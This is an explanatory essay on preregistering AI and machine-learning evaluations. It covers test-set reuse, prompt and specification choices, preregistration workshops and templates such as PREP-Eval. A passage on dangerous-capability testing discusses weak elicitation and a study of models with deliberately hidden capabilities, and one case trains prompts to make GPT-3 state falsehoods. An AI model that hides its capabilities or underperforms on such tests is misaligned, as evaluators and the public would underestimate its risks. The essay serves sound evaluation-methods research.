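*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier research on how far posts spread on social media. Using the same data and type of model, researchers predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts with almost 100% accuracy, but explained about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Few posts reach ten re-posts, so always predicting "no" would also be right nearly every time. A team could report either result from an untouched test set, and readers would reach opposite conclusions about how predictable the spread of posts is.

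Repeated use also wears a test set out. Suppose the chemistry team tries 20 prompts on its 500 questions, and that the model's true accuracy is 71% with every one of them. Each score will typically miss 71% by about two points through chance alone:

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 500) ≈ 0.02

If the 20 errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average nearly 75%. Choosing the highest score would by itself produce almost the four-point gain Lena required before she would call a model better. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the model answers the same questions with every prompt and will make many of the same mistakes.

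Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a technical remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The researcher never sees the test set and instead sends each query to a program that can read both the training data and the test data. If the model's scores on the two are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. The test set therefore remains usable for many more queries than it otherwise would, although the program has to stop after it has reported a certain number of large gaps. Researchers don't have to disclose their queries, so they can still run many comparisons and publish only one.

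The extent of the damage that reuse has done to real benchmarks is less clear. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reuse. This is reassuring about rankings on those two benchmarks, but it is not evidence about choices such as the baseline or the number of unreported runs.

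### Three workshops on reviewing before the results

The first organized attempts to bring registration into machine learning mostly concerned what reviewers reward. In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) invited papers for a workshop at ICCV, a large computer vision conference. They complained that reviewers preferred small benchmark improvements to good ideas, and that authors added unrelated tweaks to reach a record score, which made the main contribution hard to judge. They proposed accepting papers before anyone had run the experiments, and called this preregistration, though it was closer to a registered report.

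Authors had to submit a paper without results by July 20, 2019, and then had eleven weeks to run their experiments. The trial was small; ICCV's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) lists five papers, and *Journals starting with prer* on VisionBib, a computer vision index, lists seven.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted two larger workshops. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) asked reviewers for the first workshop to judge the quality of the experimental design and the case for the idea. Authors had to make that case from theory or earlier evidence because they had no results yet. The PMLR volume *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers, each combining a proposal with its results. The workshop's program also includes a talk on a proposal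 missing from the volume, so apparently not everyone finished.

The drop-out is much clearer in the 2021 workshop. According to the organizers' website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by September 19 and received decisions on October 22. The organizers accepted ten proposals, and the teams had until early May 2022 to submit full papers. Reviewers would then check only that the teams had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. The proceedings contain three papers, according to dblp's listing, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*.

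The workshop published results for only three of the ten proposals, which is poor for a format meant to get negative results into print. The other seven teams may have been disappointed by their results, run out of time or published elsewhere. The website lists all ten proposals, so readers can see which results are missing, as they can with a registry of medical trials. But acceptance in advance only helps if authors finish the study, and a workshop paper may be too small a reward for months of work on a failed idea.

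In *The pre-registration workshop*, their NeurIPS abstract for the 2021 event, the organizers called the 2020 workshop a "successful pilot study" and mentioned several requests to repeat it. The abstract doesn't define success, and the organizers had no comparison with ordinary papers to show whether the format had improved the research. dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no edition after 2021.

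Registered reports were hard to fit into AI conferences. In a 2021 column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen pointed out that AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with one deadline and one round of review, whereas a registered report needs two rounds with an unpredictable gap between them. Journals don't have this problem, but when Gundersen checked the submission guidelines of the twenty top-ranked AI journals, none offered registered reports, though eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data. Gundersen set out to argue against the format but concluded that there was no case against it, at least for research that tests a hypothesis.

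### The debate in language processing

The fullest argument about preregistration took place in natural language processing (NLP). In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which were themselves preregistered. They thought NLP experiments were similar enough to psychology experiments that most of the usual preregistration questions would apply, with the model taking the place of the participants.

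Their draft forms differ by type of paper. For an ordinary experiment, authors would record the hypothesis, the metric and the exact software that computes it, the model's settings, the dataset and how they will split it, and how familiar they already are with the data. For a reproduction of someone else's result, they would state the margin of error that still counts as success. For a study of a system's mistakes, they would list the mistakes they expect and describe how they will sample the outputs, which should discourage them from printing a few hand-picked examples.

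Preregistration is difficult in NLP because researchers mostly reuse public datasets, which exist long before the plan is written. But "data" can mean the test questions, the model's outputs or people's judgments of those outputs. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept a plan written after the questions are public, as long as nobody has yet seen the outputs or the scores.

 

They also wanted journals to offer registered reports, so that researchers with an accepted plan could take their time without fear that a rival would publish first. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, answered with a dialogue between Zeny, who favors registration, and Socart, who doubts it. The dialogue assumes that reviewers must approve each plan, and several of Socart's objections are much weaker against a private, unreviewed plan.

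**Separating tests from exploration.** Socart objects that many NLP projects begin with curiosity about a model and have no hypothesis to register. For example, a 2019 study of a multilingual model found that knowledge carried over best between languages with similar structures, but the researchers could hardly have listed beforehand every comparison that might turn out to be interesting. Zeny replies that this is exploratory work and needs no plan. Socart then points out that after seeing a result, researchers can search the literature for an old paper that predicted it and present their finding as a test of that prediction. A dated plan would reveal this because it would not include the borrowed hypothesis. Socart also worries that a badge for registered work would push students away from exploration, and Zeny says that would be welcome.

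Preregistration is meant to prevent HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) and selective testing. Two researchers, Ann and Bob, expect a certain training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique wins and writes the paper as though she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds one where his favorite wins. Socart argues that Ann did less harm, and that the freedom to change her story kept her from doing what Bob did. Zeny replies that Ann can publish the same finding labeled as exploratory, giving up only the false claim that she predicted it. This seems to answer Socart's objection.

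Socart argues that researchers will peek at public data and register only the ideas that look promising. Zeny proposes collecting new test data, which the field needs anyway. Socart also argues that one setting is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require trying every setting. Zeny concedes this and claims only that reviewers who haven't seen the results can't penalize a paper for negative ones. Zeny could have added that a plan naming the model, the dataset and the smallest gain that counts makes a narrow claim, which one study can refute as firmly as it can support.

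Socart expects that if plans are public, the race to be first will become a race to register. For example, Ann might drop an idea because Bob has already registered it, and Bob might then never run the study. Zeny would let both of them register, but Socart replies that a richer laboratory could then read Bob's plan and finish before him. Private registration removes the race, although two groups may then unknowingly do the same work.

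**Reducing p-hacking.** Socart suspects that people who have publicly predicted a result will try harder to find it. This is possible, but the dialogue contains no evidence that it happens in NLP.

As a compromise, Søgaard and his co-authors would require an approved plan only for confirmatory research in areas where a false finding could do serious harm, such as legal or medical decision support. Stricter checks reduce false positives but also make real effects easier to miss, and Søgaard's team considers most NLP mistakes minor and quickly corrected. They also suggest that requiring a plan might make sense for training very large language models, which is expensive to repeat.

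The argument's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are corrected quickly. Gundersen's column cites a study that could not reproduce the results of many recent papers on recommender systems, and another that found that several supposed improvements to a well-known type of image generator did not improve it. Open code makes such checks possible but does not ensure that anyone does them.

Neither proposal changed ordinary practice. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws, describes preregistration in NLP as still uncommon and cites a 2024 study as a precedent. The section "How far AI evaluators have adopted preregistration" covers more recent adoption.

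### A two-stage plan for predictive models

Hofman and colleagues proposed a simpler format than the workshops', requiring only a dated record and no reviewers. It was for predictive modeling, in which researchers use available data to forecast an outcome without necessarily explaining its causes. Researchers fill in one form before training and a second before they open the test set.

| Stage | What researchers may do | What they record before moving on |
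|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Look at each variable, but not at how the variables relate to the outcome | Form A: question, outcome, input variables, training and test data, filtering, metrics, baselines |
| Training and validation | Try models and settings freely | Form B: final method, seeds and settings, any earlier access to the test data, secondary analyses, changes to form A |
| Test | Score the final model | Any departures from the forms, in the paper |

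Researchers can wait until form B to specify the type of model because the test set guards against bias from that choice. A researcher who tries 50 models on the validation set and tests only the winner still gets an unbiased score. The test set doesn't guard against bias from the choice of outcome or metric, so researchers specify those on form A. They may revise form A after seeing validation scores, which leaves some room for choosing a flattering metric, but they have to report the change.

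To see how people would use the forms, the team watched six PhD students work through them in 90-minute sessions. The students' task was to predict teenage depression using a 2016 survey of American high-school seniors, with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, they received a copy of the data with the values shuffled, so they could study each variable without finding out which ones were related.

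The students found it hard to commit to a plan. Several listed options where the form asked for a decision, and the researchers had to remind them to choose. One wanted to register the problem both as predicting a category and as predicting a number. Another planned to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the average because of the plan. Registration enforced discipline in that case, but it may also have kept the student from using a better method.

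In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three described going back to the test data, for example by adjusting the model and testing it again. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure, and four mentioned that it would curb machine learning's equivalent of p-hacking, so some evidently agreed with the idea without understanding what it required.

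Hofman and colleagues believe that some of the students would have produced biased estimates without the forms. The sessions can't establish that, because all the students used the forms and had researchers there to prompt them. The sessions do show that the forms are usable and that people won't learn from a form alone why they should open the test set only once.

The scheme also assumes that researchers train the model themselves. A team evaluating a finished language model may do no training and can see a score minutes after writing a prompt, so it has no natural pause in which to fill in form B. The section "What a preregistration for an AI evaluation contains" describes later templates that deal directly with language models and agents.

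## How testing an AI system differs from a psychology experiment

Psychologists developed their preregistration forms for studies in which every observation costs money and usually comes from a new participant. A released language model answers within seconds, and researchers can run the same test on it a thousand times. These differences change what a preregistered plan has to contain and how much readers can infer from the date it was registered.

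### Cheap repeats with the same participant

Experiments that use language models as stand-ins for human participants can cost very little. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran four economics experiments on versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for about $50. *Out of One, Many* (2022), which used GPT-3 to imitate survey respondents, reports bills ranging from $29 to $119. Those figures cover only the final runs. The researchers mention that they made others but don't give the cost. Budgets limit how many unreported versions of an experiment psychologists can run, but they hardly constrain researchers at these prices.

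*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) argues that ordinary preregistration cannot protect studies that use an already released LLM from p-hacking. Readers normally trust a preregistered plan because the data did not exist when the researchers filed it. With a released model, a researcher can run the analysis, look at the outputs and immediately revise the analysis, as often as they like, before filing a plan.

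Suppose Lena tries her chemistry prompt on Monday, likes the score, preregisters her plan on Tuesday and runs the official test on Wednesday. If she has turned off the model's randomness, Wednesday's outputs will be nearly the same as Monday's. Her plan predates the official results, but she already knew roughly what they would be when she filed it.

Psychologists also run pilots, but on different people from those in the main study. If a pilot with 20 students produces a striking result by chance, the result will probably disappear in the main study. The chemistry team's pilot uses the same model as its main study, so any quirk the pilot reveals will remain. This makes pilots more useful for designing a test, but makes a prediction filed afterwards less impressive. The plan should therefore disclose what the team has already run on that model, and the final test should use questions that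 the pilot did not. The section "What a preregistration for an AI evaluation contains" describes Vaccaro's proposed template, which includes this history. Thomas and colleagues would also run the final test on a model that has not been released yet.

In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues place pilots after registration and ask evaluators to document any resulting changes. They also warn about covert "post-registration", in which someone files a plan for a study that is already finished. They expect feedback on the plan to discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study cannot incorporate. This deterrent works well when a study takes months, but it is much weaker when an evaluator can accept the changes and rerun everything the same afternoon.

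Because tests of a model are easy to repeat, researchers can also give the same simulated person every version of a question. In one of Horton's experiments, 100 simulated people each divided a road-safety budget five times. Each time, the question presented a different option as the current policy, or presented none. Human participants might have noticed the manipulation and tried to be consistent. The model had no memory of the earlier versions, so each simulated person's answers could be compared with one another. This works only if nothing carries over from one question to the next, and the plan should state how the researchers will ensure that.

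### Choices that multiply

Vaccaro lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments with AI agents and sorts them into seven groups. Here, an agent is a language model that acts as a participant, sometimes with tools or other agents.

| Group | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, randomness settings, computing budget, whether it has extra training |
| Surrounding software | Memory, tools, system instructions, number and roles of agents, batching of requests |
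| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, amount of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks, individual questions, number of runs in each condition |
| Processing of outputs | How to read an answer from the text, what to do about refusals, what counts as valid, when to retry |
| Analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of metrics, exclusions |
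| Reporting | Which models and prompts to mention, whether to disclose pilots, when the hypothesis appeared |

Psychologists would recognize the last two groups and most of the design choices. They also write instructions for participants, but they can't set how randomly a person answers or erase the person's memory between questions.

The way a team counts refusals can change a model's score by several percentage points. Suppose a model answers 355 of 500 chemistry questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and refuses 45, perhaps because they mention toxic compounds. Its score is 71% if the team counts refusals as errors and 78% if it drops them. If the team asks those 45 questions again, and the model gets 15 right and the other 30 count as errors, the score is 74%. Each rule is defensible, and a short report might leave out which one the team used.

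The number of possible results grows quickly because every choice combines with every other. Ten prompts, three randomness settings, three rules for refusals and two graders give 10 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 scores for one model on one set of questions. Each complete set of choices is called a specification.

According to Vaccaro, experiments on people give researchers many choices but are expensive to repeat. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to repeat but leave fewer choices, because the test set and the metric are fixed. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to repeat and leave many choices. The same can be true of a language-model benchmark if its organizers publish only the questions, since evaluators then choose the prompt, how to handle retries and often the grader.

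To show how much specifications can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a well-established bias in which people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen. The simulation used every combination of:

- nine models from three families
- three system prompts, which told the model to act like a person, offered it an incentive or did neither
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
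- three ways of presenting the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move toward the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

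A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on the specification. Checking several models wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports consistent anchoring "across three models from different families and architectures". There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and the researcher may have chosen these three after seeing the results for all nine.

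The range of results somewhat overstates the damage from arbitrary choices, because some of the variation may be real. An outlier rule is a technical choice, but models and questions may really differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring. If one model shows the bias and another does not, a good paper would report that difference as a finding. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models are subject to anchoring, but the simulation does show that one favorable specification is weak evidence for a general claim.

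A team can register a single specification, or register the whole set it will run and how it will combine the results. Vaccaro points out that committing to three models and reporting all three gives much better evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

Researchers face similar choices when they use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to grade another model's answers. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies, such as deciding which political position a text supports. They used 18 models and several prompts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. By choosing among these models and prompts, a researcher could have found a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, hidden 98.1% of the true effects, and reversed the direction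 of 68.3% of the true effects.

These percentages describe what someone determined to mislead could achieve. Baumann and colleagues also estimated that honest researchers would reach incorrect conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, even with the best models they tested. Most of these errors were missed effects. Differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that their analysis explained, so careful prompt writing would not have removed the risk.

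Registering the model and prompt prevents a researcher from selecting a convenient grader, but it doesn't reduce the 31% error rate, because a grader fixed in advance can still be wrong. The plan also needs a check against human judgments. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using only 100 human labels gave a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for combining human and model labels without a statistical correction.

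### What counts as the sample

In most psychology experiments the sample is a group of people, and question 7 of the AsPredicted form asks how many. If the chemistry team asks one model 500 questions ten times each, it could give at least three answers: one model, 500 questions or 5,000 outputs.

Horton observed in a 2023 paper that an experiment on a single language model might seem to have a sample of one. Researchers can get varied answers by assigning the model different personas, allowing some randomness or using several models. In the paper's February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning asked GPT-4 whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They combined four prices with six political personas and collected 100 answers for each combination, or 2,400 in all. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. The repeated answers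 are good evidence of how GPT-4 responds to those prompts, but they are not equivalent to answers from 100 separate people.

The right number depends on what the team wants to claim:

- A claim about how well the model would do on other chemistry questions needs many questions.
- A claim about how consistently it answers needs many runs of each question.
- A claim about language models in general needs many models, preferably from different developers.

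Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes results look too precise. If the chemistry model gives the same answer every time, running each of the 500 questions ten times adds no information about other chemistry questions. The margin of chance error is still about two points, but a team that treats all 5,000 outputs as independent would calculate 0.6 points.

Large samples can also make trivial differences statistically significant. If a team observes success rates of 50% with one prompt and 51% with another in 100,000 runs of each, the p-value is below .00001. Few psychologists could recruit enough participants to make such a small effect significant. A plan for an AI evaluation should therefore state the smallest difference that would matter as well as the number of runs. Lena, for example, required a gain of at least four points.

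### Models that change or disappear

OpenAI and other companies have no obligation to keep a model available, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same one. Horton defends AI experiments by pointing out that psychologists don't expect to test the same people again years later either. But a psychologist can recruit new people from much the same population, whereas the replacement for a withdrawn model may behave quite differently.

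Results can depend heavily on the model version. Horton found that the most capable version of GPT-3 changed how it divided money when told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, while less capable versions did not. A team using one of the less capable versions would have concluded that such instructions have no effect. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3, and the 2026 revision of Horton's paper uses newer models for its main experiments. If a GPT-3 result does not appear in a newer model, it could have been a false positive or true only of GPT-3.

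Vaccaro adds that a model's behavior can change even when its name and version number do not. A plan should therefore give the exact version and the dates of testing, and the team should record all inputs and outputs. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, researchers can record a digital fingerprint of the file and keep a copy. For a model that exists only on a company's servers, the plan should also say what the team will do if the company withdraws it during the study.

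### A reproducible result can still be a selected one

Suppose a team tries ten prompts on a difficult test. All ten are equally good, and with each of them the model would answer 50% of questions correctly in the long run. The team scores each prompt on its own set of 100 independent questions. By the same calculation as for the chemistry team's 20 prompts, chance alone will typically move each score by about five points. The highest of ten such scores will, on average, be about 1.54 times that distance above the true rate:

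50% + 1.54 × 5% ≈ 58%

The team reports the winning prompt's score of 58% and publishes the code, the prompt and the 100 questions. Anyone who reruns the code with the same model and the randomness turned off should get 58% again, but should expect 50% when trying the prompt on 100 new questions.

A psychologist can't repeat an experiment as exactly as an AI researcher can. Replications in psychology use new participants, so a lucky result tends to shrink, and readers have learned to trust findings that hold up. A rerun of an AI experiment can look like a successful replication while reusing methods that were selected because they gave the desired result. Thomas and colleagues describe a researcher who has a language model judge from food diaries whether a diet program worked, and who rewords the prompt until the answer is yes. Another lab could run the reported prompt on the same diaries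 and get much the same answer.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) repeats earlier advice to report how many prompts failed and what distinguished the successful ones. In the example, readers who knew about the other nine prompts would expect the best score to be too high. The team could also choose its prompt on one set of questions and report the score from another, as machine-learning researchers do with validation and test sets. The team can commit to this in a preregistration before it knows which prompt will score highest.

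### When a low score is the convenient one

Psychologists usually hope to find an effect, and most safeguards against p-hacking are designed for that case. A company testing whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon may instead hope for a low score, which would support releasing the model. A high score may require expensive safeguards or a delay. If the company tried the ten prompts from the example and reported only the lowest score, it would expect to report about 42%.

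Carro and colleagues note that commercial developers have strong incentives to present their systems favorably, which can mean overstating both performance and safety. They compare this with the drug industry, where companies wanted to show that a drug worked and had reason to play down its side effects. In this respect, medicine is a better precedent for safety testing than psychology. A researcher who wants to warn the public about a model may have the opposite bias and prefer an alarming score.

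Weak elicitation is the counterpart of p-hacking in a test for dangerous capabilities. Elicitation means bringing out the best performance a model is capable of, for instance by improving the prompt, providing tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further on the task. A developer who puts little effort into this can get a low score without selecting among results. A team may do so unintentionally if it keeps working on its prompts while the score seems suspiciously high and stops when the score looks reassuring, much as some physicists stopped looking for bugs once their result agreed with theory.

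Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that companies were drawing out too little of their models' ability in tests and so underestimating them. In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts alone could plausibly produce a change of this size. A model with an independent 15% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in eight attempts 73% of the time. Which score is relevant depends on whether a user tries once or can try repeatedly and recognize a success.

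Prompting alone may not reveal everything a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* tested ways to recover capabilities that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task, only fine-tuning (further training on examples) revealed what one of the models could do. The experiment shows that a low score after prompting can underestimate a model's ability, though it doesn't show how often ordinary models hide capabilities.

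A psychologist typically wants to know the average effect under specified conditions, but a safety evaluator often wants to know the most that a capable misuser could get from the model. Fixing the prompt in advance can therefore make a safety test worse. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time with the registered prompt, and the team later discovers that it reaches 60% when it can search the web. If the team follows the plan exactly and reports only the 20%, readers will underestimate the danger.

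A better plan for such a test specifies both the search and the final measurement in advance. The team can register the methods it will try, the time and computing power it will use, and the rule for stopping. It then chooses the best setup on practice questions and scores it on new ones, which removes the upward error in the best-of-ten example. If someone later finds a stronger method, the team should report the higher score and disclose the change, because omitting the score to stick to the plan would mislead readers about the risk. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations, puts elicitation experiments in the same step as designing the protocol.

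Nobody has established how much elicitation effort is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests matching what a motivated bad actor would do, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and calls the right amount an open question. The EU's AI code of practice also leaves room for judgment. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer could see a low score and then decide that its elicitation had met this standard. Registering a description of the imagined misuser before testing, including their budget and skill level, would make that harder.

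The plan should also say what score would change the developer's conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, and none specified what result would have falsified its conclusion about the model's capabilities. If that result isn't specified, a developer can explain away a high score as easily as a psychologist can explain away a failed prediction.

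### Two objections: low cost and open code

Horton doubted in 2023 that preregistration would work for AI experiments. He thought registries work for ordinary experiments because each experiment has a substantial fixed cost, but if an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds", "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". He preferred a norm that anyone should be able to rerun the whole experiment at the push of a button and check whether small changes in wording affect the result.

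Vaccaro replies that the low cost of testing makes preregistration more necessary. Expense used to limit how many specifications a researcher could try, and a preregistered plan can partly restore that limit. Vaccaro also points to registries for meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. A meta-analysis costs almost nothing, but researchers widely endorse registering the plan because there are so many ways to choose the studies and outcomes.

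Vaccaro is right that researchers need more restraint when repeating a test is cheap, but a plan restrains only those who file it before they start searching for a result. Horton's objection is strong against a plan that is only a dated form, and weaker against one that discloses earlier runs and reserves new questions for the final test. Low cost also allows a more ambitious plan. A team that can run 2,430 specifications for a modest sum can register all of them and report the full range of results, which few psychologists could do.

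Horton was also writing about a different use of language models. He wanted economists to explore ideas on simulated people before testing them on real ones, so a later human experiment could expose a false lead. An evaluation of the model itself has no such follow-up experiment. Carro and colleagues also note that some evaluations are expensive, and Horton's reasoning supports a registry for those.

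The 2026 revision drops the remark about registries from its conclusion. Horton, Filippas and Manning now compare "prompt hacking" to p-hacking and recommend countering it by publishing all the code and showing that the result holds under many variations of the prompt. For the snow-shovel experiment, they translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty other versions, ten that changed details such as the product or the event and ten intended to produce different answers.

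Others go further and argue that open code makes preregistration unnecessary, because machine-learning researchers already share code and anyone can rerun an AI experiment far more cheaply than a study of people. Vaccaro accepts that rerunning the code shows whether a reported specification gives the reported result. But the published code need not include the prompts, models and settings that the researchers tried and abandoned. Outsiders would have to look for those alternatives themselves, and reviewers with deadlines and limited budgets rarely will. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that once an analysis is finished, readers can hardly distinguish a manipulated choice of model and prompt from a legitimate one.

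Open code is still more useful in AI evaluation than in psychology. In the best-of-ten example, an outsider with the code and 100 new questions could find for a few dollars that the 58% was too high. Results from variations of the prompt are even better evidence, provided the researchers report all of them. Readers can check this against a registered list. These remedies require someone to run the tests while the model is still available. They are hardest to apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, where publishing the questions could be harmful. None of the three model reports on chemical and biological tests included an example question from its benchmarks.

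### The two fields compared

| | Psychology experiment | Test of an AI system | What the plan should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying again | New people, more money, often weeks | Often minutes and a few cents or dollars | Disclose earlier runs |
| Pilot | Different people | Usually the same model | Keep pilot questions out of the final test |
| Choices | Mainly design and analysis | Also model, software, prompt, settings, retries and grader | Fix them, or list every combination the team will run |
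| Sample | Usually people | Questions, runs or models | Say what the claim covers and what difference matters |
| Repeating it years later | New people from a similar population | The model may have changed or gone | Record the version and dates, and plan for withdrawal |
| Exact rerun | Impossible | Often possible, but repeats any selection | Score the chosen setup on new questions |
| Convenient result | Usually an effect | High for useful abilities, often low for dangerous ones | Set the elicitation effort and the score that would cause concern |

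## What a preregistration for an AI evaluation contains

No single standard exists for preregistering an AI evaluation. Researchers can use van Miltenburg's draft forms for language processing, Hofman's two forms for predictive modeling, or newer templates that deal directly with language models. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports on a new initiative, Evals-consensus, that aims to build agreement on how to run evaluations in general.

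The three approaches below serve different users. Vaccaro wrote a template for researchers who run behavioral experiments on AI agents. PREP-Eval guides an evaluation project from its goals to its final report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses internal plans to prepare for tests it must finish quickly.

### Fixing the whole setup

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template specify in advance almost everything that could affect a result. They give the model's exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because "GPT-4" could mean any of several versions. They record every prompt word for word, including system instructions and worked examples. If the model looks up documents during the test, they also describe the document collection and the search method.

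The settings include how random the model's answers are and the limits on length, time and retries. Published papers often omit such details. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) examined 55 papers on pipelines that include language models and found that 75% lacked controls on randomness.

When a language model grades the answers, researchers register its version and prompt too, and explain what they will do if it refuses to grade an answer or if graders disagree. Researchers also state whether they will drop refusals and garbled answers, ask again, or count them in some other way. They name the main outcome, the method of analysis and the rule for interpreting the result, and label any other analyses as exploratory.

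Two parts of the template address how easy it is to rerun an AI experiment. In the pilot history, researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro thinks readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, but doesn't regard doing so as misconduct. In the attestation, researchers confirm that they have not begun collecting data. A dishonest researcher can sign this anyway, as Vaccaro acknowledges, though a false statement damages a reputation more than an omission does.

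Preregistration takes work, and researchers who follow the plan strictly may have to report an analysis they now consider inferior. Vaccaro thinks it is worthwhile despite these drawbacks. The template lets researchers postpone some choices until they have pilot results, provided the plan states the rule for making them. The section "Which changes to a registered plan are allowed" covers this.

### Planning the whole project

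Carro and colleagues based PREP-Eval on CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects. PREP-Eval has six phases, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third.

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system to test, what counts as success, the resources and the risks |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare available methods, justify a choice and specify the analysis |
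| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, circulate it for comments and register it (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Prepare the materials, run pilots, then collect and clean the data |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Interpret the results, review the process and file a final report that explains any deviations (step 6.4) |

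The first three phases contain 24 checklists, compared with AsPredicted's eight questions. Many of the checklists concern project management, such as who will do the work and what happens if the money runs out. Evaluators can omit team members' names and exact timelines from the registered version. They can publish the plan or show it only to selected people, such as a review board.

PREP-Eval separates the purpose of an evaluation from its technical objectives. A company might want to know whether a face recognition system is good enough to replace its current one. From that purpose, the evaluators can work out which measures they need, including error rates for different races, ages and genders, and performance in poor light. Carro and colleagues complain that many evaluators decide what to measure without saying why.

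Success can also mean that the evaluation was precise enough, whatever it found about the system. For example, evaluators can set a maximum margin of error. This is useful alongside a pass mark, because a test with a large margin of error can miss a serious problem.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. In one, researchers had trained a program to write prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. The target in the reconstructed plan was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to over 70%. The researchers reached 74%, but on only 100 prompts, which mostly concerned a few political topics. Carro and colleagues point out that the researchers' paper gave no margin of error and that the plan should have included a measure of how varied the prompts were. With 100 independent prompts, the margin would be about nine points either way, so the true rate could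 easily be below 70%.

They wrote that plan after the study was published, as they did for four of the other cases. The remaining case is hypothetical. The cases are useful examples of how to fill in the checklists, but they can't show whether registering a plan would have improved the studies.

### Preparing for a short testing window

Government testers may get access to a new model only shortly before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a pilot scheme in which automated tests take a few days, tests with more manual work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks. The institute therefore uses what it calls preregistration, in which it designs its experiments, drafts the report of the results and has both reviewed before it sets up access to the model.

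The plan has four parts:

- **Background:** how the evaluation relates to earlier research and to a particular route by which AI could cause harm
- **Methodology:** the tasks, the comparison with people or other models, the scoring, and how the team will analyze and present the results
- **Elicitation protocol:** how the team will look for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's abilities
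- **Expected form of the results:** the kinds of claims and headline statements the report will make

The preregistration doesn't include the final prompts and settings, because the team can only find them once it has the model. To avoid overestimating the model's ability, the institute searches for the best setup on one group of tasks and measures performance on another. It also calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts.

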